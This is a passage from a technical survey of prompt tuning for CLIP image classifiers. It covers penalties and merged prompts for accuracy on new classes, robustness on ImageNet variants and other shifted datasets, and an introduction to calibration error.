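Adding the same penalty to other methods seems more like trading accuracy on base classes for accuracy on new ones. CoCoOp gained 3.1 points on new classes and lost 2.5 on base classes, and ProGrad gained 4.0 and lost 3.8. Both ended at about 74.7% on new classes, half a point above zero-shot CLIP.

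### Opposed gradients

In KgCoOp, the cross-entropy and the penalty act on the same context tokens. Marouf and colleagues measured whether two such terms compete. They started from prompts that CoOp or KgCoOp had tuned and continued training with MergeTune, a 2026 method whose loss includes cross-entropy and a penalty on the cosine distance from the zero-shot class vectors. At the end, they computed each term's gradient over the full training set and took the cosine of the angle between the two:

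| Dataset | Starting from CoOp | Starting from KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | −0.955 | −0.923 |
| Food101 | −0.776 | −0.528 |
| Caltech101 | −0.716 | −0.289 |
| OxfordPets | −0.211 | −0.580 |

A negative value means that the steepest way to reduce one term increases the other. But negative values are what one should expect at this stage. Write L for the cross-entropy and R for the penalty. When training has minimised L + λR, the gradients cancel:

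∇L = −λ∇R

The cosine is then exactly −1, unless both gradients are zero. The measured values are above −1 because training had only roughly converged and MergeTune's loss has a third term. The table therefore shows that the two terms have different minima, but not that their conflict causes the drop in accuracy on new classes. R is only a stand-in for that accuracy, since it is computed from the names of base classes.

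Marouf and colleagues base a lemma on the same equation. At a point that satisfies it, no small change to the prompt can reduce both terms, because any direction that reduces L must increase R. If the gradients aren't zero, neither term is at its own minimum. Changing λ, or replacing R with another penalty, only gives a different compromise.

This holds for any two smooth losses, and it doesn't imply that two prompts would do better than one. Suppose a prompt were a single number v, with L = v² and R = (v − 10)². Equal weights give v = 5 and a loss of 25 on each term. Two separate numbers could reach 0 and 10, which minimize L and R respectively, but averaging them for use in one classifier gives 5 again. A real prompt has thousands of dimensions, where the path between two prompts may pass through better points than training a single prompt would find, but only experiments can show whether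 it does.

### Penalties that treat all classes alike

Marouf and colleagues also argue that a penalty should not depend on which classes are in the training set. Their condition, class-permutation invariance, requires the penalty to stay the same when the order of the classes changes. KgCoOp's penalty meets this condition because it gives every class the weight 1/N. A penalty would violate it by giving "beagle" more weight than "pug" because of their training images.

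They claim that breaking the condition lowers accuracy on new classes by at least

I / log K

where I is the information that the prompt contains about the base labels and K is the number of new classes. The idea is that a prompt has limited room, and whatever it stores about particular base classes takes up space that could have served the new ones. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The class-specific penalty leads to a different prompt from the symmetrical one. Two penalties can share a minimum, and the bound may then be zero.
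- Both prompts contain the same total amount of information. This fails if one penalty is stronger than the other.
- Once the prompt is known, the base labels carry no information about the new labels. This is doubtful when both halves belong to one family, such as breeds of cats and dogs.
- The prompt with the symmetrical penalty uses its room for new classes as efficiently as information theory allows. Real training falls short of that.

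The third assumption is especially problematic because several of the benchmark's datasets split the classes of one family (cars, flowers or aircraft) into two halves. A shared context should be most likely to transfer in these cases.

The experiments don't strongly support the claim either. Marouf and colleagues tried seven changes to the single-prompt loss on Caltech101 and Flowers102. One change broke the condition by weighting the penalty by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each parameter. It still raised the harmonic mean by about 0.2 points on both datasets, about as much as adjusting λ did. A symmetrical penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to zero-shot CLIP's gained 0.4 points on Caltech101 but lost 2.4 on Flowers102, where zero-shot CLIP is often wrong. Marouf and colleagues use the bound to motivate their design and don't rely on its size.

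### Two prompts merged at test time

Their own repair, Decoupled Mode Connectivity (DMC), gives each objective its own prompt. Both prompts start from a CoOp or KgCoOp prompt. One learns to classify the base classes, and the other stays near the zero-shot vectors. At test time, DMC mixes their class vectors and rescales the result to length one:

w = normalise(w_general + α · (w_special − w_general)), with α = 0.20

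Averaging two separately trained classifiers often works badly, so at each training step DMC also minimises the cross-entropy of a mixture of the two, weighted by a random α between 0 and 1. The final vectors can be stored, so classifying an image takes no more computation than with CoOp.

Averaged over three runs and 11 datasets, DMC's harmonic mean was 0.78 points higher than MergeTune's when both started from CoOp (77.23 vs. 76.45) and 0.33 points higher when both started from KgCoOp (76.76 vs. 76.43). The 76.76 is practically the same as KgCoOp's harmonic mean without further training.

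The separate figures for base and new classes come from the best of three runs on each dataset, so they overstate how well both methods typically do. Starting from CoOp, MergeTune reached 80.8% on base classes and 74.0% on new ones, while DMC reached 83.7% and 74.9%. DMC improved both numbers on nine of the 11 datasets, so it usually didn't gain accuracy on one set of classes by losing it on the other. Starting from KgCoOp, it improved both on only four datasets, and most of the gain was on base classes. In its best runs from CoOp, DMC was still less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of StanfordCars, Flowers102, FGVCAircraft and DTD.

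The second prompt contributes less than one might think. On four datasets, the average harmonic mean was:

| Method | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MergeTune, one prompt | 81.5 | 79.3 |
| DMC, two prompts | 81.8 | 78.1 |

Without the penalty, both of DMC's prompts specialised in the base classes and the result was worse than with one prompt. Most of the benefit comes from staying near the zero-shot vectors, as in KgCoOp. (The DMC row leaves out a further term that keeps the specialised prompt's predictions similar to zero-shot CLIP's, which added 0.1 points.)

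However, when Marouf and colleagues paired the specialised prompt with the zero-shot vectors instead of the trained general prompt, the harmonic mean fell by 2.5 points on Flowers102 and 7.4 on EuroSAT. The general prompt evidently keeps something useful from CoOp's training, even though its vectors are close to the zero-shot ones.

α is hard to choose without data from the new classes. Accuracy on held-out images of base classes kept rising up to α = 1, and choosing α by that accuracy lowered the harmonic mean by 7.2 points in one test on Flowers102. Treating half of the base classes as if they were new led to the same poor choice, because training had already covered both halves. Marouf and colleagues instead picked 0.20 using the real new classes of Flowers102 and Caltech101, and this setting came within 0.2 points of the best result on average across eight other datasets. KgCoOp's λ of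 8 likewise gave the best harmonic mean in a sweep that included new classes. Someone who tunes a prompt on dogs and cats and later adds "fox" would have to assume that these settings carry over.

### Flatter minima

Another group of repairs changes the optimiser. A sharp minimum is one where the loss rises steeply if the trained numbers change slightly, and such minima often go with poor results on new data. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for context tokens V whose neighbours also have a low loss:

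minimise over V the maximum of L(V + ε), for all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

SAM takes one step of length ρ up the gradient, computes the gradient there, and uses the new gradient to update the original V.

Rajoli, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *SAMPLe*, argue that prompts are particularly likely to end up in sharp minima because they have so few trainable numbers. They also worry that SAM alone may settle for a flat region with a high loss. Let g be the gradient on the current batch of images and ε* SAM's uphill step. They split g into a part that points along the running average of earlier gradients and a remainder, b, at right angles to it. Their optimiser then minimises

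L(V) + L(V + ε* − α · b)

The first term keeps the ordinary loss low. The second favours flat minima, and b directs the search using what is specific to the current batch, because following the average gradient too closely can lead SAM back to sharp minima. In plots for CoOp on ImageNet, the loss was flatter and lower than with two earlier variants of SAM. Rajoli and colleagues also report better generalisation when they add the optimiser to CoOp, CoCoOp and three other methods.

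It is less clear why flatness should help with new names. L contains only the base classes, so a flat minimum means that small changes in the context hardly affect the classification of dogs and cats. Adding "fox" introduces a new name but does not change the context. Flatness might still help indirectly if it stops the context from relying on finely tuned values that work only for the training names.

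### Prompts in both encoders

The repairs with the highest accuracy on new classes train more than a text prompt. PromptSRC, from 2023, inserts trainable vectors into several layers of both encoders while the original weights stay frozen. Its name stands for prompting with self-regulating constraints, which limit how far the tuned model can move from the original:

loss = cross-entropy + a · Σᵢ |wᵢ − wᵢ⁰| + b · |f − f⁰| + KL(p ‖ p⁰)

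The superscript 0 marks the text vectors, image vector and class probabilities computed without trained prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. PromptSRC also averages the prompts from successive rounds of training and computes the wᵢ⁰ from many hand-written templates, so that no single round or template has too much influence.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold*, use a similar approach with a geometric explanation. They suppose that CLIP's vectors lie near a curved surface of fewer dimensions, a manifold, and that training on a few images pushes them off it towards accidental features such as backgrounds. Their method, ManiPT, has cosine penalties for both image and text vectors, and it adds the original vector to the tuned one before classifying:

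f = normalise(f_original + f_tuned)

The text vectors are handled the same way. The sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them, so if the prompts turn a vector by 40 degrees, the vector the classifier uses turns by only 20.

The average results on the 11 datasets, with PromptSRC's as Yang and colleagues reprint them, are:

| Method | Where it trains prompts | Base classes | New classes |
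|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nowhere | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| KgCoOp | Text encoder | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| CoOp with DMC, best runs | Text encoder | 83.7% | 74.9% |
| PromptSRC | Both encoders | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| ManiPT | Both encoders | 85.8% | 78.7% |

PromptSRC and ManiPT exceed zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on new classes without losing accuracy on base classes. A large part of the new-class gain comes from EuroSAT, where PromptSRC gained 9.9 points and ManiPT gained 19.7. On the other ten datasets, their average gains over zero-shot CLIP were 1.1 and 2.9 points.

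Yang and colleagues also tested ManiPT with parts removed. Without the penalties or the addition of the original vectors, the prompts scored 82.9% on base classes and 64.2% on new ones. The penalties alone raised the score on new classes by 12.3 points, to 76.5%, and left the base classes at 82.9%. Adding the original vectors as well raised the scores to 85.7% on base classes and 77.6% on new ones.

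The last 1.1 points on new classes came from better reference texts. ManiPT uses a language model to write several descriptions of each class, and keeps the class's text vector close to the average of their vectors instead of the vector for "a photo of a [class]". ATPrompt, from 2025, adds words for attributes to the trained prompt. In the results that Marouf and colleagues reprint, it raised CoOp's accuracy on the new classes of UCF101 from 56.1% to 65.0%, with almost no change on the base classes. That is still below the 77.5% that zero-shot CLIP scores on the same new classes. Richer wording seems to help, but it doesn't replace keeping the text vectors close to the original ones.

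Yang and colleagues' evidence for the manifold explanation doesn't apply to CoOp. They found the 64 directions in which CLIP's original image vectors vary most, then measured how much of the variation after tuning lay outside them. ManiPT drifted less than another method with prompts in both encoders and was more accurate on new classes. CoOp doesn't change the image vectors, so its drift on this measure would be zero, yet it still loses accuracy on new classes. Like the PAC-Bayes bounds, Yang and colleagues' bound on the error doesn't cover new classes.

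### What a successful repair proves

With text-only prompts, the success of a distance penalty is weak evidence about why CoOp fails on new classes, since a strong enough penalty recovers zero-shot CLIP. Training may make the prompt forget general knowledge, distort the similarities between classes or end in a sharp minimum. Keeping the text features closer to those of zero-shot CLIP should help in each case, and stopping training early might too.

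On base classes, KgCoOp kept 11.4 points of CoOp's 13.3-point gain over zero-shot CLIP while recovering nine-tenths of the accuracy that CoOp lost on new classes. Fitting the base classes therefore did not require most of that loss, but ordinary cross-entropy training does not penalize it. Telling the possible causes apart would require comparing prompts that are equally far from the zero-shot vectors and differ in only one respect, such as sharpness.

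Some of the trade-off between base-class and new-class accuracy may be real, though. On Flowers102, all nine tuned methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison scored at least 94% on the base classes, compared with 72% for zero-shot CLIP, but none matched zero-shot CLIP's 77.8% on new classes.

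## Tests on shifted images

CoOp usually beats the hand-written prompt it replaces when the classes stay the same and only the kind of image changes. But it gains less on unfamiliar images than on ordinary photographs, and averaging many hand-written prompts does about as well without any training.

### ImageNet and its four variants

The standard test applies a prompt trained on 16 ImageNet images per class, unchanged, to four other datasets that share ImageNet's class names. ImageNet-V2 is a new sample of photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 sketches of all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes with 7,500 unaltered photographs that its creators chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

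Zhou and colleagues ran this test in the original CoOp paper. With a ViT-B/16 image encoder and four context tokens, the results were:

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoOp's gain | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73% | 71.73% | +5.00 | 65.85% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.83% | 64.56% | +3.73 | 56.26% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.15% | 47.89% | +1.74 | 34.77% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.77% | 49.93% | +2.16 | 35.68% |
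| ImageNet-R | 73.96% | 75.14% | +1.18 | 58.43% |
| Average of the four variants | 57.18% | 59.38% | +2.20 | 46.29% |

CoOp was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on every dataset. Compared with its gain on ImageNet, its gain was about three-quarters as large on ImageNet-V2, the variant most like ImageNet, but only about a third as large, on average, on the other three variants. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the variants was therefore wider for CoOp (12.35 points) than for zero-shot CLIP (9.55 points).

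The linear probe uses the same image vectors as CoOp, so its much lower scores must come from its class vectors, each learned from only 16 photographs. The small training set probably explains much of the loss on shifted images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI adapted its best CLIP model to ImageNet, raising its accuracy there by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, with only a slight loss on shifted images. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists this model as a linear classifier and reports that it averaged 71.8% on five shifted datasets, compared with 73.3% for zero-shot CLIP. It lost 1.5 points, compared with 10.9 in the 16-shot test, but it also had a larger image encoder.

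### Where CoOp lost accuracy

Zhou and colleagues compared CoOp with zero-shot CLIP on the ImageNet variants, using four image encoders and either 4 or 16 context tokens. CoOp scored higher in 26 of the 32 comparisons. All six losses were on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, and five were with 16 tokens. The largest was 1.5 points, on ImageNet-R with ViT-B/32. The only loss with 4 tokens was 0.2 points, with the same dataset and encoder.

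Four tokens did better than 16 on the ImageNet variants in 15 of 16 cases. On ImageNet itself, 16 tokens were slightly better for three of the four encoders, so choosing the length by ImageNet accuracy would usually mean picking the worse prompt for shifted images. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the longer context overfits. Wortsman and colleagues had a similar problem when they fine-tuned CLIP's weights. Small changes in the training settings had large effects on shifted accuracy, and they couldn't tell which settings were best from accuracy on the training task.

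As in the few-shot tests, the zero-shot baseline was a single hand-written prompt. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested the same CLIP models with 80 hand-written prompts per class, averaging their text vectors. Putting the two studies together gives these averages over the four variants:

| Image encoder | One hand-written prompt | 80 hand-written prompts | CoOp, 4 tokens | CoOp, 16 tokens |
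|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.6% | 42.8% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 46.5% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.8% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 48.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 59.6% | 59.4% | 58.4% |

The differences between the second and third columns are too small to mean much, particularly as they come from separate evaluations, but the results suggest that CoOp's whole gain on the variants is available without training. With ViT-B/16, CoOp scored higher on ImageNet-V2 (64.6% against 62.5%), while the 80 prompts scored higher on ImageNet-R (77.8% against 75.1%). Some hand-written ImageNet templates name a style, such as "a origami [class]", which may help with renditions. Tuning a prompt on photographs does nothing to favor such styles.

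### Relative and effective robustness

Whether CoOp made CLIP more robust depends on the definition. Write A_ref for accuracy on the ordinary test set and A_shift for accuracy on a shifted one. If f is the original model and f′ the adapted one, then

relative robustness = A_shift(f′) − A_shift(f)

On the shifted test sets, CoOp with ViT-B/16 and four tokens is on average 2.2 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, while the linear probe is 10.9 points less accurate. Comparing accuracy on shifted images is enough for a user who only wants to know which prompt will classify more sketches correctly.

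Relative robustness doesn't separate a model that copes better with unfamiliar images from one that is simply better at the task. Among models trained on ImageNet, higher accuracy on ImageNet nearly always comes with higher accuracy on its variants. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, effective robustness:

effective robustness = A_shift(f) − β(A_ref(f))

The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with a given ImageNet accuracy. To find β, researchers plot shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy for many such models. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes show the logit of the accuracy, log(A/(1 − A)), and this line gives β. A model's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus the value β gives for its ImageNet accuracy.

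*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy when tested on ImageNet-V2 instead of ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. People do about equally well on both datasets.

Zhou and colleagues did not report effective robustness, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that the line has a slope of one and passes through the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 tested by Wang and colleagues, which scored 76.13% on ImageNet, 62.70% on ImageNet-V2 and 22.20% on ImageNet-Sketch. Then logit β(A) is logit A − 0.64 for ImageNet-V2 and logit A − 2.41 for ImageNet-Sketch. In points, this gives:

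| Model (ViT-B/16) | V2: raw gap | V2: effective robustness | Sketch: raw gap | Sketch: effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 5.9 | 9.4 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| CoOp, 4 tokens | 7.2 | 7.3 | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Linear probe | 9.6 | 5.9 | 31.1 | 20.1 |

The raw gap is a poor substitute for effective robustness. CoOp's gap widened more on sketches (3.3 points) than on ImageNet-V2 (1.3), but its effective robustness fell less on sketches (1.5 points) than on ImageNet-V2 (2.1). An ordinary model that improved from 66.7% to 71.7% on ImageNet would be expected to gain 3.3 points on sketches and 5.8 on ImageNet-V2, but CoOp gained only 1.7 and 3.7. The exact numbers depend on the assumed line, and with a slope of 1.5, the fall on sketches would be 2.6 points. Either way, CoOp seems to lose only a little of CLIP's effective robustness, while the linear probe loses about a third.

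The other two variants, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, don't suit this calculation. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so accuracy on it doesn't rise linearly with ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues leave it out of some of their plots for that reason. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes classification easier. Zero-shot CLIP scores higher on it than on ImageNet, so the gap is negative. A fair comparison would use ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes.

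A simpler measure is accuracy on the shifted images divided by accuracy on the ordinary ones. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) report this ratio alongside effective robustness in *Interpreting CLIP* and find that the two lead to similar conclusions. For the ViT-B/16 models above, the ratio is 86% for zero-shot CLIP, 83% for CoOp and 70% for the linear probe.

Crabbé and colleagues also mention a study by Shi and colleagues that added YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, as a second reference dataset alongside ImageNet. With both datasets as references, none of the models studied, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. This complicates claims about CLIP's robustness, because effective robustness compares models at a given score on a particular dataset, and the ranking can change with the dataset.

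### Learned words on the trend line

Wang and colleagues plotted learned prompts against the line for ImageNet models, but they used their own method, CLIP-Auto, rather than CoOp. CLIP-Auto adds real vocabulary tokens to the class name and swaps them one at a time for others that lower the classification loss. It then combines several of the resulting prompts. They compared it with the 80 hand-written prompts on six CLIP models and seven shifted datasets, including two made from video frames.

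The learned words raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points on average and left average accuracy on the shifted datasets unchanged. On ImageNet-R, all six models got slightly worse. CLIP-Auto's effective robustness must therefore be a little lower than that of the hand-written prompts, but its accuracy on shifted images remains far above the trend line for standard ImageNet models. CoOp's results were similar, except that it also improved accuracy on shifted images because it started from a weaker baseline.

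Wang and colleagues conclude that the image vectors determine most of a model's robustness and that optimising the prompt has limited impact. The linear probe shows that the class vectors still matter, since a model with good image vectors can perform badly if its class vectors are poor.

### Why prompts are not the source of CLIP's robustness

Fang and colleagues looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness by changing one part of the method at a time. To test the role of language in training, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on these images and texts using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The model trained with text was no more robust than the one trained with labels. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder, frozen or not, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

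Fang and colleagues then did the reverse, removing nearly all the language. They pre-trained an image encoder on only the pictures from YFCC-15M, then fine-tuned it with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and had similar effective robustness. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images.

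They also tested over a hundred ways of writing the prompt for a trained CLIP model. They put the class name in OpenAI's templates, used it alone, or surrounded it with random words. They also varied the number of templates from 1 to 80 and took class names from OpenAI, the dictionary WordNet, or both. Accuracy changed substantially. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model worse, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

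Effective robustness can rise even when accuracy falls on both datasets. Replacing a quarter of zero-shot CLIP's answers with random guesses lowers its accuracy from 66.7% to 50.1% on ImageNet and from 60.8% to 45.6% on ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet-V2 accuracy expected from the rough line falls further, from 51.4% to 34.6%, so effective robustness rises from 9.4 to 11.1 points. A small fall in effective robustness, like CoOp's, is therefore no reason to prefer the old prompt if accuracy went up on both datasets.

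If CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the variety of its training images, most of it should be in the image encoder, which prompt tuning does not change. A tuned prompt could then preserve or reduce that robustness, but would be unlikely to increase it.

### Visual factors and shape

An average over a dataset can hide a new weakness, such as trouble with small objects. Tu, Deng and Gedeon tested for such weaknesses in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), using ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation photographs for factors such as pose, lighting and size. They compared accuracy on photographs with a given factor to overall accuracy, for 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 fine-tuned ones and 127 models without language-image training. Zero-shot CLIP was more robust than the other models on six of ten factors, including colour, texture and unusually small objects,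 but less robust on pose and partly visible objects.

Tu and colleagues then adapted CLIP in several ways and checked whether the results stayed on the trend of the zero-shot models. CoOp's results did, while standard fine-tuning performed above the trend on patterns and partly visible objects and below it on texture and unusually large objects. CoOp also kept CLIP's confidence well calibrated. The comparison uses the trend of zero-shot CLIP rather than of ImageNet models, and the pictures are ordinary ImageNet photographs. It therefore shows that CoOp's errors have the same profile as CLIP's, but doesn't measure effective robustness on new kinds of image.

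A second test used images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow shape rather than texture. People rely mostly on shape, and models that do the same may perform better on sketches.

| Adaptation on ImageNet | Shape bias, ViT-B/32 | Shape bias, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.575 | 0.473 |
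| CoOp | 0.549 | 0.472 |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss | 0.561 | 0.448 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.401 | 0.345 |

Standard fine-tuning reduced the shape bias by 0.13 to 0.17, and CoOp reduced it by at most 0.03. Tu and colleagues suggest that methods keep the bias if they preserve the association between images and texts. A simpler explanation for CoOp is that its image encoder still represents shape and texture exactly as before. Contrastive fine-tuning changed the image encoder using the same ImageNet images and still kept most of the bias, so neither training on ImageNet nor changing the encoder is enough to destroy it.

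### What the ImageNet variants leave out

All four variants test prompts learned from the same training set, which shows mostly everyday objects that zero-shot CLIP already recognises fairly well. A prompt that starts out good needs little change, and keeping it close to its starting point is a safe way to preserve robustness. The variants contain no images with artificial damage, such as noise or blur, and no specialised material such as X-rays. CLIP may also have seen some of the test images during pre-training. Wang and colleagues checked for this overlap and concluded that it could explain part of CLIP's apparent robustness.

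Tests on shifted images also don't measure reliance on spurious correlations in a controlled way. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, a model may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. A direct test would pair each class with a background in the training images and change the pairing in the test images. Zhou and colleagues gave this risk as a reason to test CoOp on shifted images, but a sketch differs from a photograph in so many ways that the result is weak evidence about whether the model relies on backgrounds.

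They came closer with DOSCO-2k, a benchmark of seven datasets in which the test images have contexts absent from the training images. A network trained to recognise places identifies the contexts. Each dataset provides 1,600 training images and 400 for choosing the best version of the prompt. Average accuracy on the unseen contexts was:

| Image encoder | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
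| ResNet-50 | 60.9% | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.9% | 68.5% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.8% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.2% | 73.3% | 72.7% |

CoOp beat zero-shot CLIP in 27 of 28 cases and fell 0.2 points behind in the other, on pets with a ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16, the largest gains were on human actions (66.1% to 78.2%) and aircraft (24.4% to 32.4%), both much larger than the gains on the ImageNet variants. But Zhou and colleagues give no accuracy for familiar surroundings, so the gains may have been even larger there. CoOp clearly learned something about the classes that holds in new surroundings, though some of what it learned may apply only to the old ones.

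### Damaged images and other tasks

CLIP loses its advantage under artificial distortions and deliberate attacks. Wang and colleagues found it 11.8% less robust on average than ImageNet-trained models with the same architecture. It was especially weak when they wrote the name of a wrong class on the picture, which caused a 34.7% drop. Learned prompts made little difference. Under one type of attack that needs no access to the model's internals, CLIP with ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 42.8% with hand-written prompts and 40.3% with learned ones, against 75.5% for the ImageNet model.

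*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of adaptation methods on corrupted inputs, covering 11 methods, 96 kinds of image corruption and 87 kinds of text corruption. It tests a different kind of model, in which CLIP's image encoder passes its output to a language model that writes a caption or answers a question. The trained prompt goes into the language model, and CLIP's text encoder is not used.

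Prompt tuning did badly here even on clean data. It scored 44% to 47% on the question-answering dataset VQAv2, while full fine-tuning scored 66.8%. It did no better than guessing on a task of judging statements about pairs of pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded its robustness scores on every task except captioning, where it kept about 68% of its clean score on damaged images, practically the same as full fine-tuning. They call this fraction "relative robustness", so the term has a different meaning in their paper. Longer prompts improved clean scores but did not reliably make the models more robust, and more training data often made the methods less robust.

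These figures are not evidence about CoOp, because CoOp adjusts a classifier that already works, while these prompts had to teach a language model to use pictures. The question-answering scores are also an imperfect measure of robustness to damaged images, because the methods kept more than half of their accuracy on all three tasks that included text when Chen and colleagues replaced every picture with a blank one.

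### Satellite and medical images

CLIP's training images came from the web, so satellite or medical pictures are unfamiliar to it from the start. Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski (2025), in *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, tested CoOp on nine datasets of aerial and satellite images, with ViT-B/16 and four context tokens. Zero-shot CLIP with the prompt "a satellite photo of [class]" averaged 61.1%. The trained methods averaged:

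| Shots | CoOp | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 81.9% | 76.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 82.7% |

With 16 images per class, CoOp gained at least 15 points over zero-shot CLIP on every dataset. With one image per class, it lost 3 points on MLRSNet, the largest dataset, with 47 classes. The linear probe caught up with CoOp as the number of images grew, and with 16 images per class it was slightly ahead on EuroSAT.

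Here the training and test images come from the same dataset, so the shift is between CLIP's pre-training and the task. Dimitrovski and colleagues also tested each 16-shot prompt on the other eight datasets. Of the four prompt-learning methods they compared, those that also put prompts in the image encoder usually did best. CoOp and CoCoOp did best only in isolated cases, where the two datasets were similar. The comparison left out zero-shot CLIP, so it doesn't show whether a prompt tuned on one kind of aerial image works better on another kind than an untuned prompt. The class names also differ between datasets.

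Brahma, Roy and Biswas (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning*, tested MaPLe, which trains prompts in both encoders, on a wider range of subjects. Each test had five classes, so guessing gives 20%. With one training image per class, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 75.5% on EuroSAT and from 28.1% to 77.8% on handwritten characters, but only from 22.4% to 32.0% on skin lesions. On chest X-rays, MaPLe reached only 21.3% with one image per class and 23.3% with five. Where zero-shot CLIP was already good, tuning lowered accuracy slightly, from 81.0% to 79.8% on aircraft and from 99.21% to 99.17% on a small version of ImageNet.

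Brahma and colleagues looked for a way to predict this before any training. They measured the average distance between the text vectors of different classes, m_T, and between the average image vectors of different classes, m_V, and combined them:

difficulty = 1/m_T + 1/m_V − 2

The score is high when CLIP places the classes close together. Across nine datasets, its correlation with zero-shot accuracy was −0.71. Three had placeholders for class names, and Brahma and colleagues set m_T to 0.1 for them by hand. For the six with real names, the correlation is about −0.94, which is strong but based on very few datasets. The score does not predict whether tuning will succeed. Skin lesions and EuroSAT have similar scores, 1.5 and 1.3, but tuning gained 10 points on one and 28 on the other.

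### New hospitals, regions and cameras

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice. Its test images come from different hospitals, different regions and years, or different wildlife cameras from those in the training set. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, used three of its datasets to test a trained frame of pixels around the image. The text prompt was hand-written and stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't measure how CoOp would do, but its baselines are useful. Accuracy on the shifted test images was:

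| Method | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images | Tumour tissue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 14.1% | 13.5% | 52.7% | 26.8% |
| Trained pixel frame | 51.7% | 32.9% | 89.8% | 58.1% |
| Linear probe | 66.7% | 36.3% | 84.9% | 62.6% |

The tissue task has two classes, and zero-shot CLIP was barely better than guessing between them. A linear probe scored 36 points higher than zero-shot CLIP on these datasets, although it had scored 11 points lower on the ImageNet variants. Zero-shot CLIP was weak here, so training a probe could do little harm, and what the probe learned from one set of hospitals or cameras was still useful for the others.

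## Tests of confidence and of rejecting unknown classes

CLIP's softmax rule gives every answer a probability, which a system may act on, for example by sending uncertain images to a person. CoOp's probabilities are usually about as reliable as zero-shot CLIP's for classes in the training set, but they are often far too high for classes added later. For images that belong to none of the listed classes, the effect of tuning depends on the score the system uses to reject them.

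### Expected calibration error

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence, the probability of its top class, is 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. It sorts N test images into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its number of images nₖ:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

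Suppose 100 images fall into two bins:

| Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 45 (75%) | 15 points | 9 points |
| 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 5 points | 2 points |

The ECE is 11 points. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE counts both gaps as positive. Mean confidence is 78% and accuracy is 71%, a difference of 7 points. The ECE can never be smaller than that difference. A model can also have a low ECE without being accurate. For example, one that guesses at random between two equally common classes with 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

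### Confidence on base and new classes

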